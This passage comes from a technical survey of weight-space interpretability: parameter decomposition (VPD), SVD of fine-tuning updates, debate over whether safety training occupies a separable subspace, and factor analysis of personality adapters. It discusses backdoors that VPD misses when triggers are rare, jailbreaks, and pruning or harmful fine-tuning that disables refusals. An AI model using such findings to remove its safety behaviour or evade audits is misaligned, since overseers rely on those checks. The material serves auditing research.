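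APD needed too much memory for much larger networks, because each part took up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to choose the number of parts in advance, and APD used gradients to estimate the effect of removing a part, which are often a poor guide to the real effect. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems with a method called SPD. Its parts, called subcomponents, are rank-one pieces of a single matrix, and it uses random removals instead of gradient estimates. SPD handled harder toy networks than APD could, but the paper did not test it on a language model. VPD added worst-case removals.

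### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ,

where each UᵢVᵢᵀ is a subcomponent and Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce. This looks like an SVD, but the directions need not be perpendicular. There can also be more subcomponents than the matrix's rank, which leaves room for features in superposition.

The earlier matrix for flattery and agreement, M = w₁a₁ᵀ + w₂a₂ᵀ, can be split in more than one way. The SVD returned one part that writes w₁ + w₂ and another that writes w₁ − w₂. Producing w₁, the correct output for the input a₁, takes both parts. If a₁ and a₂ usually occur on different prompts, splitting the matrix into w₁a₁ᵀ and w₂a₂ᵀ usually requires only one part at a time. VPD penalises using more subcomponents than necessary, so it favours this second split.

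For each subcomponent at each token position, a separate network predicts a causal importance value g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the output depends on it. The network makes its predictions from the model's activations, so VPD does not rely on weights alone. VPD also takes a lot of compute. Going by the network's published dimensions, its eight layers hold about 400 million weights, while the matrices it was built to analyse hold 28 million.

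Training checks the predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r between 0 and 1.

When g is 1, the mask is 1 for any r and the subcomponent stays intact, but when g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on r. Stochastic masks draw each r at random. Adversarial masks use gradient ascent to find the values of r that change the output most.

Adversarial masks catch errors that random ones tend to miss. For instance, two subcomponents might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing but removing one changes the answer. Both are then causally important. With thousands of subcomponents, a random draw is unlikely to hit the most damaging combination. When the developers trained without adversarial masks, an adversary could make the output worse than random guessing. In evaluation, the adversary must use the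 same r for a subcomponent throughout a batch of text, so it tends to find systematic faults rather than exploit noise in single examples.

VPD's training objective is a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under adversarial masks |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance values |
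| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions |
| Delta penalty | The squared size of the leftover Δ |

The reconstruction losses use the KL divergence between the original and masked next-token predictions, which is zero when the two are identical. Two unrelated functions can share one rank-one matrix if one uses positive activations along the input direction and the other uses negative ones. Splitting them would not reduce the importance loss, so the frequency loss addresses these cases. It grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a subcomponent is important, so one that is important at half of all positions adds more to the loss than two that are each important at a quarter.

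Only the delta penalty measures weight size directly. A small subcomponent can have a causal importance of 1 if removing it changes the prediction, and a very large one can have a causal importance of 0.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model. The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, about twice the 18,432 singular directions that these matrices can have in total. Only 9,972 were still alive at the end of training, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. The model used 205 of these, or about 2%, at a typical token position.

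The subcomponents together reproduce the model well, with a prediction loss of 2.72 without Δ, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the subcomponents with a causal importance above zero at each position raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. So the 205 subcomponents account for much of what the model does at a position, but the rest still noticeably improves its predictions.

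The results under attack are less encouraging. The divergence from the original predictions grows quickly as the adversary gets more optimisation steps.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the adversary has raised the divergence far above that, even though it can weaken only what VPD has marked as wholly or partly unimportant.

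The researchers argue that some of this is unavoidable. In a model with superposition, many inactive mechanisms each add a little interference, which mostly cancels out. An adversary can remove only the mechanisms whose interference pushes in one direction. But they also say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that better adversarial training should help. For now, a causal importance of zero means the output changes little under most ways of removing a subcomponent, including some adversarial ones, but not all.

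VPD can also miss a backdoor whose trigger is rare. If the text used for the decomposition never contains the trigger, no loss trains the predicting network to mark the backdoor's subcomponents as important. Even a subcomponent that is fully important on the trigger would count as dead if the trigger made up fewer than one token in a million. The backdoor's weights would still be in a subcomponent or in Δ, but nothing would separate them from other unused weights.

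Editing a subcomponent provides some of the best evidence that subcomponents do what their labels suggest. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes one that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":(". The researchers replaced its output direction with the one that promotes the letter "o", and the model began to complete every emoticon as a surprised face. Side effects were about as low as with fine-tuning, although fine-tuning performed somewhat better overall. This shows control over a narrow kind of prediction, but the model had not been trained to hold conversations, so the study could not test for a trait such as sycophancy.

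An auditor would want to decompose the fine-tuning update, ΔW, instead of the full weights. Section 7.5 of the paper, on limitations and future work, suggests this in a single sentence and reports no experiment. One could hold the base weights fixed and mask only parts of ΔW. Causal importance would then show which parts of the update a particular answer depends on.

### SVD and VPD on a 13-billion-parameter model

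The day after Goodfire published VPD, bigsnarfdude (2026) reported in the blog post *SVD and VPD* using both methods on talkie-1930-13b, a model almost 200 times larger than Goodfire's. The post compares three checkpoints: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further preference training with DPO. The aim was to find out which stage of training installed an "authority register", a behaviour for which bigsnarfdude already had a linear probe (a direction in activation space that serves as a detector).

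In the supervised update to layer 5's MLP down-projection, the top output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the probe. In the four later layers tested, the similarity was between −0.08 and 0.12. For the DPO update, the similarity stayed below 0.17 in every layer, even though that update was 4 to 39 times larger. The post concludes that supervised fine-tuning wrote the authority direction into layer 5 and that later layers amplified it.

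Subtracting successive checkpoints is a sensible way to attribute a weight change to a training stage, provided that each checkpoint descends from the one before. The update sizes in OLMo 2 1B are a reason to check this, because the supervised update was much larger than the preference update. This reversal may reflect a real difference in training recipes, but subtracting the wrong parent checkpoint could also produce an unexpectedly large difference.

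Random directions in a 5,120-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so chance does not explain a cosine of 0.94. But the match may not be specific to authority, because models often have a few directions with very large activations on almost any text, and both a probe and the top direction of an update can point along one of them. Even the "low" similarities in the later layers are five to nine times the random level, which may reflect some shared structure. Comparing the update's top direction with probes for unrelated properties, and with the layer's average activation, would show whether the match is specific to authority, but the post reports neither comparison.

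For the VPD run, bigsnarfdude decomposed ten MLP matrices into 128 subcomponents each. In the layer-5 gate matrix, an average of 93 were active per token, compared with 2 to 5 in the matrices listed for layers 29, 31 and 36. In the post, bigsnarfdude takes this to mean that the authority direction at layer 5 needs many components. However, the layer-5 cosine comes from a different matrix, the down-projection, and the gate matrix does not write to the residual stream.

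The run also decomposed the full fine-tuned weights rather than the update. Much of what is active at layer 5 probably comes from pretraining, and a run on the base checkpoint would show how much. Another difficulty is that the run used only 128 subcomponents per matrix. Each matrix can have up to 5,120 singular directions, so 128 subcomponents can cover only a small part of it, whereas Goodfire used about two per singular direction. With so few subcomponents for such a large matrix, it would not be surprising if most of them were active most of the time.

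These results all come from a single run that nobody has replicated. It stopped at step 11,800 of a planned 50,000 because of the cost, and bigsnarfdude estimates that a publishable decomposition would take 200,000 steps. The post also does not report changing the weights and observing the result. The claim about behaviour could be tested directly, without further training, by deleting the top direction from the layer-5 update and checking whether the authority register disappears from the model's answers.

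## Whether a direction belongs to one trait: the case of safety training

If deleting a direction from an update stops a model from flattering its users, the direction matters for flattery, but it may matter just as much for arithmetic. An auditor has to check what else changes before calling it a flattery direction. Researchers have examined this problem most thoroughly for safety training, the stage in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. Several groups have proposed that this training relies on a small "safety subspace", a set of directions in the weights that developers could protect or strengthen. Later experiments found that the leading candidates for this subspace also affect ordinary learning.

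### Specificity and potency

A direction is specific to a trait if moving the weights along it changes that trait more than it changes other behaviour. It is potent if moving the weights along it changes behaviour of any kind more than an equally large move in a random direction does.

Suppose that changing a model's weights by the same amount along either of two directions raises its sycophancy score by 20 points. The first direction leaves arithmetic accuracy and refusals unchanged, while the second also lowers arithmetic accuracy by 15 points and halves the number of refusals. Both directions are potent, but only the first is specific to sycophancy. A researcher who tested only sycophancy could not tell them apart.

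The comparison also needs a common scale, because percentage points of accuracy and points on a harmfulness scale are different units. One solution is to divide the change in each behaviour by the change that full training on that behaviour produces.

### The case for a safety subspace

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) took the SVD of the update that safety training made to the first MLP matrix in a model's last layers. They ran requests through the model and computed σᵢ(vᵢ·a), the amount each singular part adds to the matrix's output. Unsafe requests gave large values on a few of the top parts, while safe requests gave values close to zero. Successful jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, also gave low values, so the safety update hardly acted on them. Most of this work used a small transformer trained on an artificial language,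 with some checks on Llama models.

These results are good evidence that the safety update is selective about its inputs. They don't show that its output directions serve only refusal.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the weights of Llama 2 chat models without subtracting those of a base model. They used an activation-weighted SVD to find the output directions that mattered most when the model refused harmful requests. Removing the top direction from each matrix of the 7-billion-parameter model cut average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 58% to 38%, so these directions were not specific to safety.

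Wei and colleagues then excluded the directions that ordinary answers relied on. Removing the remaining refusal directions, at most about 2.5% of the directions in each matrix, disabled most refusals while largely preserving accuracy. This is the strongest early evidence that part of a model's safety behaviour is separable. However, finding that part required examples of both refusals and ordinary answers, and ranking directions only by their importance for refusals would have missed it.

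Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained Llama 2 7B on 65,600 preference examples and found that the top six singular parts of each matrix's safety update were enough to reproduce the trained model's resistance to harmful requests. Strengthening those parts also helped preserve this resistance during later fine-tuning. The strengthened model complied with 7% of harmful requests instead of 52% after training on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, and with 9% instead of 63% after training on openly harmful examples.

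The protection was uneven. It made one attack more successful against a model whose preference training used only 22,500 examples, raising compliance from 69% to 81%. Six parts are enough to restore refusals, but they may not be specific to refusals and might also restore much of whatever else the model learned from preference training.

### Projecting useful and harmful updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested specificity more directly on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model from its released chat version to get an alignment update, then took the top k output directions of each matrix's update as the candidate safety subspace. If these directions are the columns of U_k, the matrix

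P_k = U_kU_kᵀ

keeps the part of an update that writes along them and deletes the rest.

Next, they fine-tuned each chat model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. They replaced each resulting update ΔW with P_kΔW and tested the model again. Harmful training has to undo the model's refusals, so it should depend heavily on a subspace specific to safety, while maths training should hardly depend on it.

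Their first measurement was the energy-kept ratio,

‖P_kΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²,

which is the share of the new update's energy that lies in the subspace. For k directions chosen at random in an m-dimensional output space, the expected value is k/m. The ratio rose in a straight line with k for maths and harmful updates alike, and the top alignment directions kept no more energy than random ones. One possible complication is that Ponkshe and colleagues loaded the models in bf16. If they also stored the weights in that format during training, rounding may have distorted the updates, as it did in Altaf's first experiments.

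The effects on behaviour were less uniform. The table shows the results when the researchers kept either the top quarter or a random quarter of the alignment update's singular directions. Maths accuracy is on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and GPT-4o-mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths accuracy, before → after full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
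|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

The top directions strengthened harmful learning in all five models and maths learning in four. A second control, which used directions from a random matrix, gave results close to those for the random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along the top directions has a large effect, whatever it teaches, so these directions are not specific to safety.

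The results are stronger evidence for potency than against specificity. Averaged over the five models, the top quarter of directions produced 29% of the full maths gain and 37% of the full rise in harmfulness, while the random quarter produced 19% and 17%. The top directions therefore had an advantage of about 10 points for maths and 21 for harmfulness. This difference could be noise, because the maths gains were small and a single percentage point of accuracy equals up to 14% of the full gain. But it could also reflect a modest preference for safety-related changes.

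### Removing directions from a mixed update

A developer who fine-tunes on customer data might want to filter out harm without knowing which examples caused it. Ponkshe and colleagues imitated this by training the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples. They then deleted the part of the update that lay along the top alignment directions.

Deleting more directions lowered both maths accuracy and harmfulness. Deleting the top alignment directions lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases.

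The paper's tables for this mixture give results for the opposite operation, keeping the selected directions and deleting the rest. For Qwen2.5 3B, the full mixed update raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 65% accuracy and a harmfulness of 1.69, while keeping a random half gave 64% and 1.62. The top directions again helped both kinds of learning.

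A loss of general ability does not seem to explain these results. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on the MMLU exam stayed within about a point across all projections, and the models rarely refused harmless prompts. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen did not separate safety from maths either.

### Measuring the overlap between updates

A safety subspace might exist somewhere other than the top directions of the alignment update. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates in pairs. For each update, they kept the smallest number of top output directions that together held a chosen share of the energy. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain these directions as columns, k₁ and k₂ in number, the overlap is

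‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

It is 0 when the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger.

Two random subspaces also overlap somewhat. In a d-dimensional space, a random unit vector has an average squared projection of k₂/d onto a subspace of dimension k₂. Summing over k₁ directions gives k₁k₂/d, and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ gives max(k₁, k₂)/d. For two 200-dimensional subspaces of a 2,000-dimensional space, the overlap expected by chance is 0.1.

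Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should share it, since one installs refusals and the other removes them. But these two updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. In the main comparison, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most.

This finding might instead reflect how the updates were trained. The maths and harmful updates start from the same chat model and use the same training settings, whereas the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from the developer's much longer training. Two updates with the same starting point might overlap more regardless of what they teach. Comparing the updates from two harmless tasks, such as maths and translation, would show how much overlap to expect from a shared starting point alone.

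The measure would also miss a small safety subspace. In the example with 200 directions each, one perfectly shared direction would raise the expected overlap only from 0.100 to about 0.104. Refusal could depend heavily on that direction, and the score would still barely change. In *LoX*, six parts per matrix were enough to restore refusals.

### Separating updates by their inputs

The projection P_k acts on output directions, while Jain and colleagues found their selectivity on the input side. Suppose that safety training and maths training change a matrix as follows:

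ΔW_safety = 3u·v_harmᵀ and ΔW_maths = 2u·v_mathsᵀ,

where the two input directions are perpendicular. Both updates write along u, so their output subspaces overlap completely, and deleting u from the maths update would destroy everything it taught. Yet the safety update responds only to harmful requests and the maths update only to maths. A projection on the input side would separate them perfectly.

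Real updates are much messier, but some defences that restrict updates work. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) confines later training to a "harmful-resistant null space" learned from a few hundred prompts. After fine-tuning, the harmfulness score was 3.6% with this restriction and 52.0% without it, while accuracy on the new task was nearly the same (28.0% versus 28.6%). This contradicts a broad reading of Ponkshe and colleagues' result, that any linear projection that protects safety must prevent a comparable amount of useful learning.

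Output-side projections can also fail because the model has other ways to produce the same behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after narrow harmful training. Blocking weight updates along a "persona" subspace left the rate of misbehaviour at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Removing the same subspace from the activations prevented the misbehaviour, although that experiment trained more of the model's matrices. The results probably differ in part because existing weights can write along the blocked directions, and training can activate those weights by changing their inputs.

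### Separable sets of individual weights

The strongest evidence for separability in 2026 comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, in which Orgad, Wei and colleagues studied individual weights instead of singular directions. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, excluded weights that mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero. This affected only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

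Harmful answers became much rarer, even when the researchers prevented the model from refusing. The model mostly kept its general abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing weights found with examples from one category, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers in others, such as hate speech. Removing random weights of matching size did not. The same procedure could not remove factual knowledge without wider damage, so it doesn't make every ability look separable.

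This result is compatible with the failed projections, because P_k keeps or deletes an output direction for every input to the matrix and so cannot pick out a scattered set of entries. Orgad and colleagues also found that the ability to write a harmful answer depends on largely different weights from refusal. They claim only that the weights they removed are necessary for harmful answers, because a model left with only those weights does not work.

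The effect was also not fully specific, because the altered models more often refused harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to topics where safety training teaches models to be cautious.

The stability of such sets of weights is less certain. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied published methods for finding safety-related weights to ten datasets. It measured agreement as the number of weights found with all ten datasets divided by the number found with at least one. For methods that select weights or neurons in the full model, this ratio was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 when the paper excluded weights also used for ordinary instructions.

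Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a stable safety region, but requiring agreement across all ten datasets is a strict test. In one case, where each dataset was used to select the top 1% of weights in Llama 2 7B, the ratio was 0.29, or 0.18 after the exclusion. Ten random selections of that size would share almost no weights, so the methods did find a shared core. Part of the agreement may reflect the data, because nine of the ten datasets were samples from the same source.

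Evidence from adapters is less favourable to a single safety direction. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) compared adapters trained in several domains with versions also trained on safety data. The weight changes that made the adapters safe had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028 across domains, although they affected activations similarly. An adapter and its own safe version had a similarity of 0.207. One fixed direction therefore could not make every adapter safe, but a larger subspace might.

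A separation that exists before fine-tuning may also disappear during it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that safety depends on a few directions along which small changes do unusually large damage. An update can start perpendicular to these directions and still drift towards them because the gradient changes during training. A projection computed once at the start would not prevent the drift.

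### From safety training to a narrow quirk

The alignment updates in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments change far more than safety behaviour. For example, maths accuracy rose from 5% to 20% between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The largest directions of such an update are therefore unlikely to concern only refusals.

Ponkshe and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained some base models only on safe answers to sensitive questions. The top directions of these narrower updates also strengthened both kinds of learning. But the training had not made the models very safe. Llama 2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness after it, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the released chat model. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether successful, narrow safety training has its own directions. Ponkshe and colleagues report the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter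 Llama trained with DPO on safety preferences.

An implanted quirk is a more favourable case, because the update may contain little else. The whale words that Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded ranked near the top for the model with the whale quirk, but not for a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers. This supports the view that the directions are specific to the quirk, but only against one alternative. Nobody has tested whether later maths training would also benefit from the whale model's top directions, as it did from the alignment directions.

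Orgad and colleagues found that another narrowly trained behaviour could be partly separated from broader misbehaviour. They removed a small set of weights before fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but misbehaved less on unrelated questions. Removing weights identified in one domain often also reduced this misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on another.

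How specific a direction must be depends on the auditor's claim. A monitor such as Weight Watch can catch a backdoor with a direction that also serves other purposes, provided the trigger produces an unusual activation along it. A direction labelled "sycophancy" must be more specific. If a new model's update lies mostly along the top directions of a known sycophantic model's update, the new model may be sycophantic, or it may have learned something unrelated through the same potent directions. The auditor could tell these apart by checking how strongly updates from unrelated training, such as maths or translation, lie along the same directions. When two models are trained towards opposite traits, subtracting one update from the other may also cancel some of what they share.

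## Variance across many fine-tuned models: principal components and factors of personality

A weight update reflects both the trait's training examples and the training procedure, which has some effects whatever the examples are. Comparing many updates can help separate the two, because the procedure's effects should appear in every model, while the examples' effects should vary. Personality suits this approach because researchers can train dozens of adapters that differ only in the target adjective. *Personality Vector* (2025) used weight arithmetic to control personality, merging updates into a model to strengthen or combine traits. Two projects in 2026 then studied how such updates are arranged relative to one another, one with ten adapters and the other with 134.

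### Comparing adapters without building the full updates

The update to an eight-billion-parameter model, flattened into a vector, can have close to eight billion entries. The inner product of two such vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' Euclidean lengths gives their cosine similarity.

LoRA's thin matrices allow a shortcut. With s for the scaling factor α/r, the inner product of adapters i and j within one matrix is

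⟨ΔWᵢ, ΔWⱼ⟩ = s² × the sum of all entries of (BᵢᵀBⱼ) ∘ (AᵢAⱼᵀ),

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. Adding up the results for all the matrices gives the total. The two tables in the formula are only r × r. At rank 64 each has 4,096 entries, while the ΔW of a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix has about 6.6 million. The 134-adapter project used this formula, which its wiki sets out in *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo*.

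For rank-one updates bᵢaᵢᵀ and bⱼaⱼᵀ, the formula reduces to s²(bᵢ·bⱼ)(aᵢ·aⱼ). Two adapters therefore count as similar only if they write in similar directions and respond to similar inputs. Adapters that write in the same direction but respond to perpendicular inputs have a cosine of zero.

### PCA with three adapters

The inner products of all pairs form a square table called the Gram matrix, which is all that PCA needs. Suppose that weight space has only three dimensions and that a researcher has trained three adapters:

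warm = (4, 2, 0), cold = (4, −2, 0), curious = (4, 0, 1)

The 4 stands for something that every adapter learned, such as a style of writing. The Gram matrix is

| | Warm | Cold | Curious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Cold | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| Curious | 16 | 16 | 17 |

The warm and cold adapters have a cosine of 12/20 = 0.6, even though the traits are opposites. PCA begins by subtracting the average adapter, (4, 0, ⅓), from each adapter. The same step can be done with the Gram matrix alone, by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding the average of the whole matrix. The warm–cold entry becomes 12 − 16 − 16 + 16.11 = −3.89, and the cosine drops to −0.95.

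The part shared by the three updates held 84% of their energy but contributes nothing to the variance. Of the variance, 92% lies along the difference between warm and cold, and the other 8% separates curious from the other two. Each component is a weighted merge of adapters (the first is warm minus cold), so a researcher can add it to the model like any other update and observe its effect.

### How factor analysis differs

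PCA describes all the variance in a collection of adapters, whereas factor analysis assumes that the adapters resemble one another because of a few common factors and that each also has variance of its own.

Suppose the average of a large collection of adapters has been subtracted from each one. The resulting adapters for "warm", "kind" and "generous" each consist of 3 units along a shared direction f and 4 units along a direction of their own, and all four directions are perpendicular. Each adapter then has length 5, and each pair has a cosine of 9/25 = 0.36. One factor explains all three cosines if each adapter has a loading of 0.6 on it, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The factor accounts for 36% of each adapter's squared length, a share known as the communality, and the remaining 64% is unique to that adapter.

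PCA does not make this split. For these three adapters alone, without further centring, the leading component is proportional to their sum, which is 9f plus 4 units of each private direction. About 37% of this component's energy comes from the private parts.

Psychologists arrived at the Big Five personality traits largely through factor analysis of the adjectives people use to describe themselves and others. The five are openness (or intellect), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, whose opposite is emotional stability. In those studies, the adjectives are the variables and the people are the observations. When researchers factor adapters, the traits are still the variables, but the observations are the entries of the weight vectors. These entries aren't independent, so the analysis has no true sample size.

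The analyst also has to choose a rotation, because many sets of factors reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts usually pick one in which each factor loads strongly on only a few variables.

### Ten adapters and a baseline

Baines and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, trained an amplifier and a suppressor for each of the Big Five traits on Llama 3.1 8B. A written "constitution" described each character. A teacher model used it to write pairs of answers, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the in-character answer. They then fine-tuned the model on its own reflections and conversations in character.

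Each of the ten adapters changed its own trait more than the other four traits. The changes stayed strong when the researchers cut the adapters' rank to as low as 1, which supports rank truncation's premise that one direction per matrix can carry a trait.

Every amplifier's weight update had a negative cosine similarity with its suppressor's. Baines and colleagues then ran PCA on 11 points, the ten adapters plus the unmodified model, whose update is zero. Amplifiers and their suppressors lay on opposite sides of the unmodified model along the first four components.

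Some of this opposition comes from the training data. DPO pushes a model towards one answer and away from another, so if the answers rejected for the amplifier resemble those preferred for the suppressor, the two runs push the weights in roughly opposite directions from the start. Baines and colleagues saw the pattern only in versions of their pipeline where the teacher wrote both answers. The opposition may reflect how they built the pairs as much as how the model represents personality.

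The tenth and last component separated the unmodified model from all ten adapters. Baines and colleagues wondered whether it was a bias introduced by the pipeline, and tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along it. The shifted adapters lost their traits. The traits could depend on something in this component, but one failed correction does not establish that.

Eleven points are too few to support strong conclusions. They always fit exactly into ten dimensions, so ten components will account for all the variance whatever the adapters learned. In a space of billions of dimensions, some direction will also separate almost any one point from the other ten. The last component can still be important. If all ten adapters share a part of length c, their squared deviations from the mean along it, together with the baseline's, add up to 0.91c². An amplifier at +t and a suppressor at −t contribute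 2t² along their trait's direction, so the shared part would rank below that direction even if c were 40% larger than t.

Behavioural tests give better evidence that the pipeline itself has an effect. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter on a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. When a user wrongly objected to an answer, this adapter raised the rate of unwarranted apologies almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. Without the control, readers could easily have attributed the amplifier's whole increase to agreeableness.

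Hussain, Italiya and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives*, plotted 15 Mistral 7B adapters on their first two principal components. The adapters were trained on interviews with people who scored high, middling or low on each of the Big Five traits. All 15 were distinct on the plot, but low neuroticism lay near high openness. Without repeated runs or scrambled data for comparison, it is unclear whether such closeness is meaningful.

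### Five factors from 134 adjectives

The larger study has repeated runs and scrambled controls. Its main write-up, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), is a draft blog post dated 8 September, with some results pending. The draft is part of the persona-curvature wiki (2026), which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compiled from the project's files. The adapters are public on Hugging Face, so other researchers can check the geometry.

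The researchers trained a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3.5-4B for each of 134 personality adjectives. A hundred of the adjectives are standard Big Five markers, twenty per trait and covering both poles, and the other 34 come from a broader list of personality words. All the adapters used the same 445 prompts and the same random starting matrices. As in *Persona Cartography*, each preference pair contrasted the character with its opposite.

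Adapters for adjectives at the same pole of a Big Five trait had an average cosine of 0.24, compared with −0.08 for opposite poles. Factor analysis gave five factors, which the researchers compared with the Big Five using Tucker's congruence coefficient. This is the cosine between a factor's loadings and an ideal pattern of +1 for adjectives at one pole of a trait, −1 for those at the other and 0 for the rest. The square of the coefficient is the share of the factor's squared loadings that follows the ideal pattern.

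| Factor | Closest Big Five trait | Congruence | Share following the ideal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 | 43% |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 | 33% |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 0.41 | 16% |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 | 29% |
| Imagination | Intellect | 0.68 | 47% |

Psychologists usually require a similarity of 0.85 before they call two factors fairly similar, and none of the five comes close. Fearful withdrawal, which is scored so that its positive end means less fear, is almost as similar to extraversion (0.34) as to emotional stability. The Big Five are recognisable in these weights, but the factors differ from those found in people.

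The researchers also chose the number of factors, extracting five so that they could compare them with the Big Five. The standard test keeps factors that are stronger than those in random data of the same sample size. According to *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram*, another page of the wiki, it keeps five factors with an assumed sample size of 150, nine with 1,528 and 14 with 20,000. On average, the five factors account for only 32% of each adapter's variance, so most of what distinguishes one adjective from another lies outside them.

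Information about traits is also spread widely through the model, so an auditor would probably not find a single matrix that stores agreeableness. In a test summarised in the wiki's *Weight-space geometry*, an adjective's Big Five trait could be identified from the update to a single matrix 64% of the time on average, compared with 76% for all 248 adapted matrices together and 20% by chance.

### Scrambled data and swapped names

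The researchers retrained 100 of the adapters on scrambled data, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in exactly half of each adjective's pairs. The prompts and texts stayed the same, but the pairs no longer favoured a consistent character. Factor analysis of the retrained adapters found no factors. The structure therefore does not come from the prompts, the vocabulary or the training settings alone.

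In another control, the researchers labelled each adapter with a different adjective from the one whose data it was trained on. This produced eight factors, which matched the Big Five labels no better than chance. When the researchers relabelled each adapter by its training data, the original five factors returned with congruences of 0.98 to 1.00. This rules out the possibility that the method finds the Big Five whatever the labels, and also checks that retraining on the same data gives the same geometry.

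*The null control arms* also reports two small effects where none were expected. With swapped names, adjectives at the same pole were still more similar than opposites by 0.017, compared with 0.24 in the real set. The scrambled adapters also formed clusters that matched the labels slightly better than chance. With dozens of tests, a few chance results are likely, and neither effect is large enough to undermine the main finding.

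The controls don't show that weights reveal more than the training text. In *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, an earlier experiment by the same project, the geometry of the updates did no better than embeddings of the training text (vectors that summarise its meaning). An auditor with the training data might therefore learn as much by reading it.

### Sycophancy among the adjectives

The project also trained adapters for "sycophantic" and "obsequious". *Alignment-relevant traits in the geometry* reports that the sycophantic adapter had a cosine of 0.52 with the agreeableness axis, which is the difference between the averages for agreeable and disagreeable adjectives. The researchers had predicted this alignment. They had also predicted that the sycophantic and obsequious adapters would be the closest pair, because their constitutions were about 90% identical. But the two were about 60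 degrees apart, while the closest pair in the main set was 54 degrees apart.

An angle of 60 degrees has a cosine of 0.5, so the sycophantic adapter was about as close to agreeableness in general as to an adapter trained on nearly the same description. Averaging twenty adapters cancels much of what is peculiar to each, which makes high cosines with an axis easier to reach. Even so, an update along the agreeableness axis could come from a model that flatters its users or from one that is merely kind.

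### Why a second random start gives a cosine of 0.018

The researchers retrained the adapters for 40 of the adjectives on the same data, starting from different random matrices. The two adapters for the same adjective had an average cosine similarity of only 0.018. An automatic check in the project's code therefore labelled the geometry as noise, but the researchers later withdrew that verdict.

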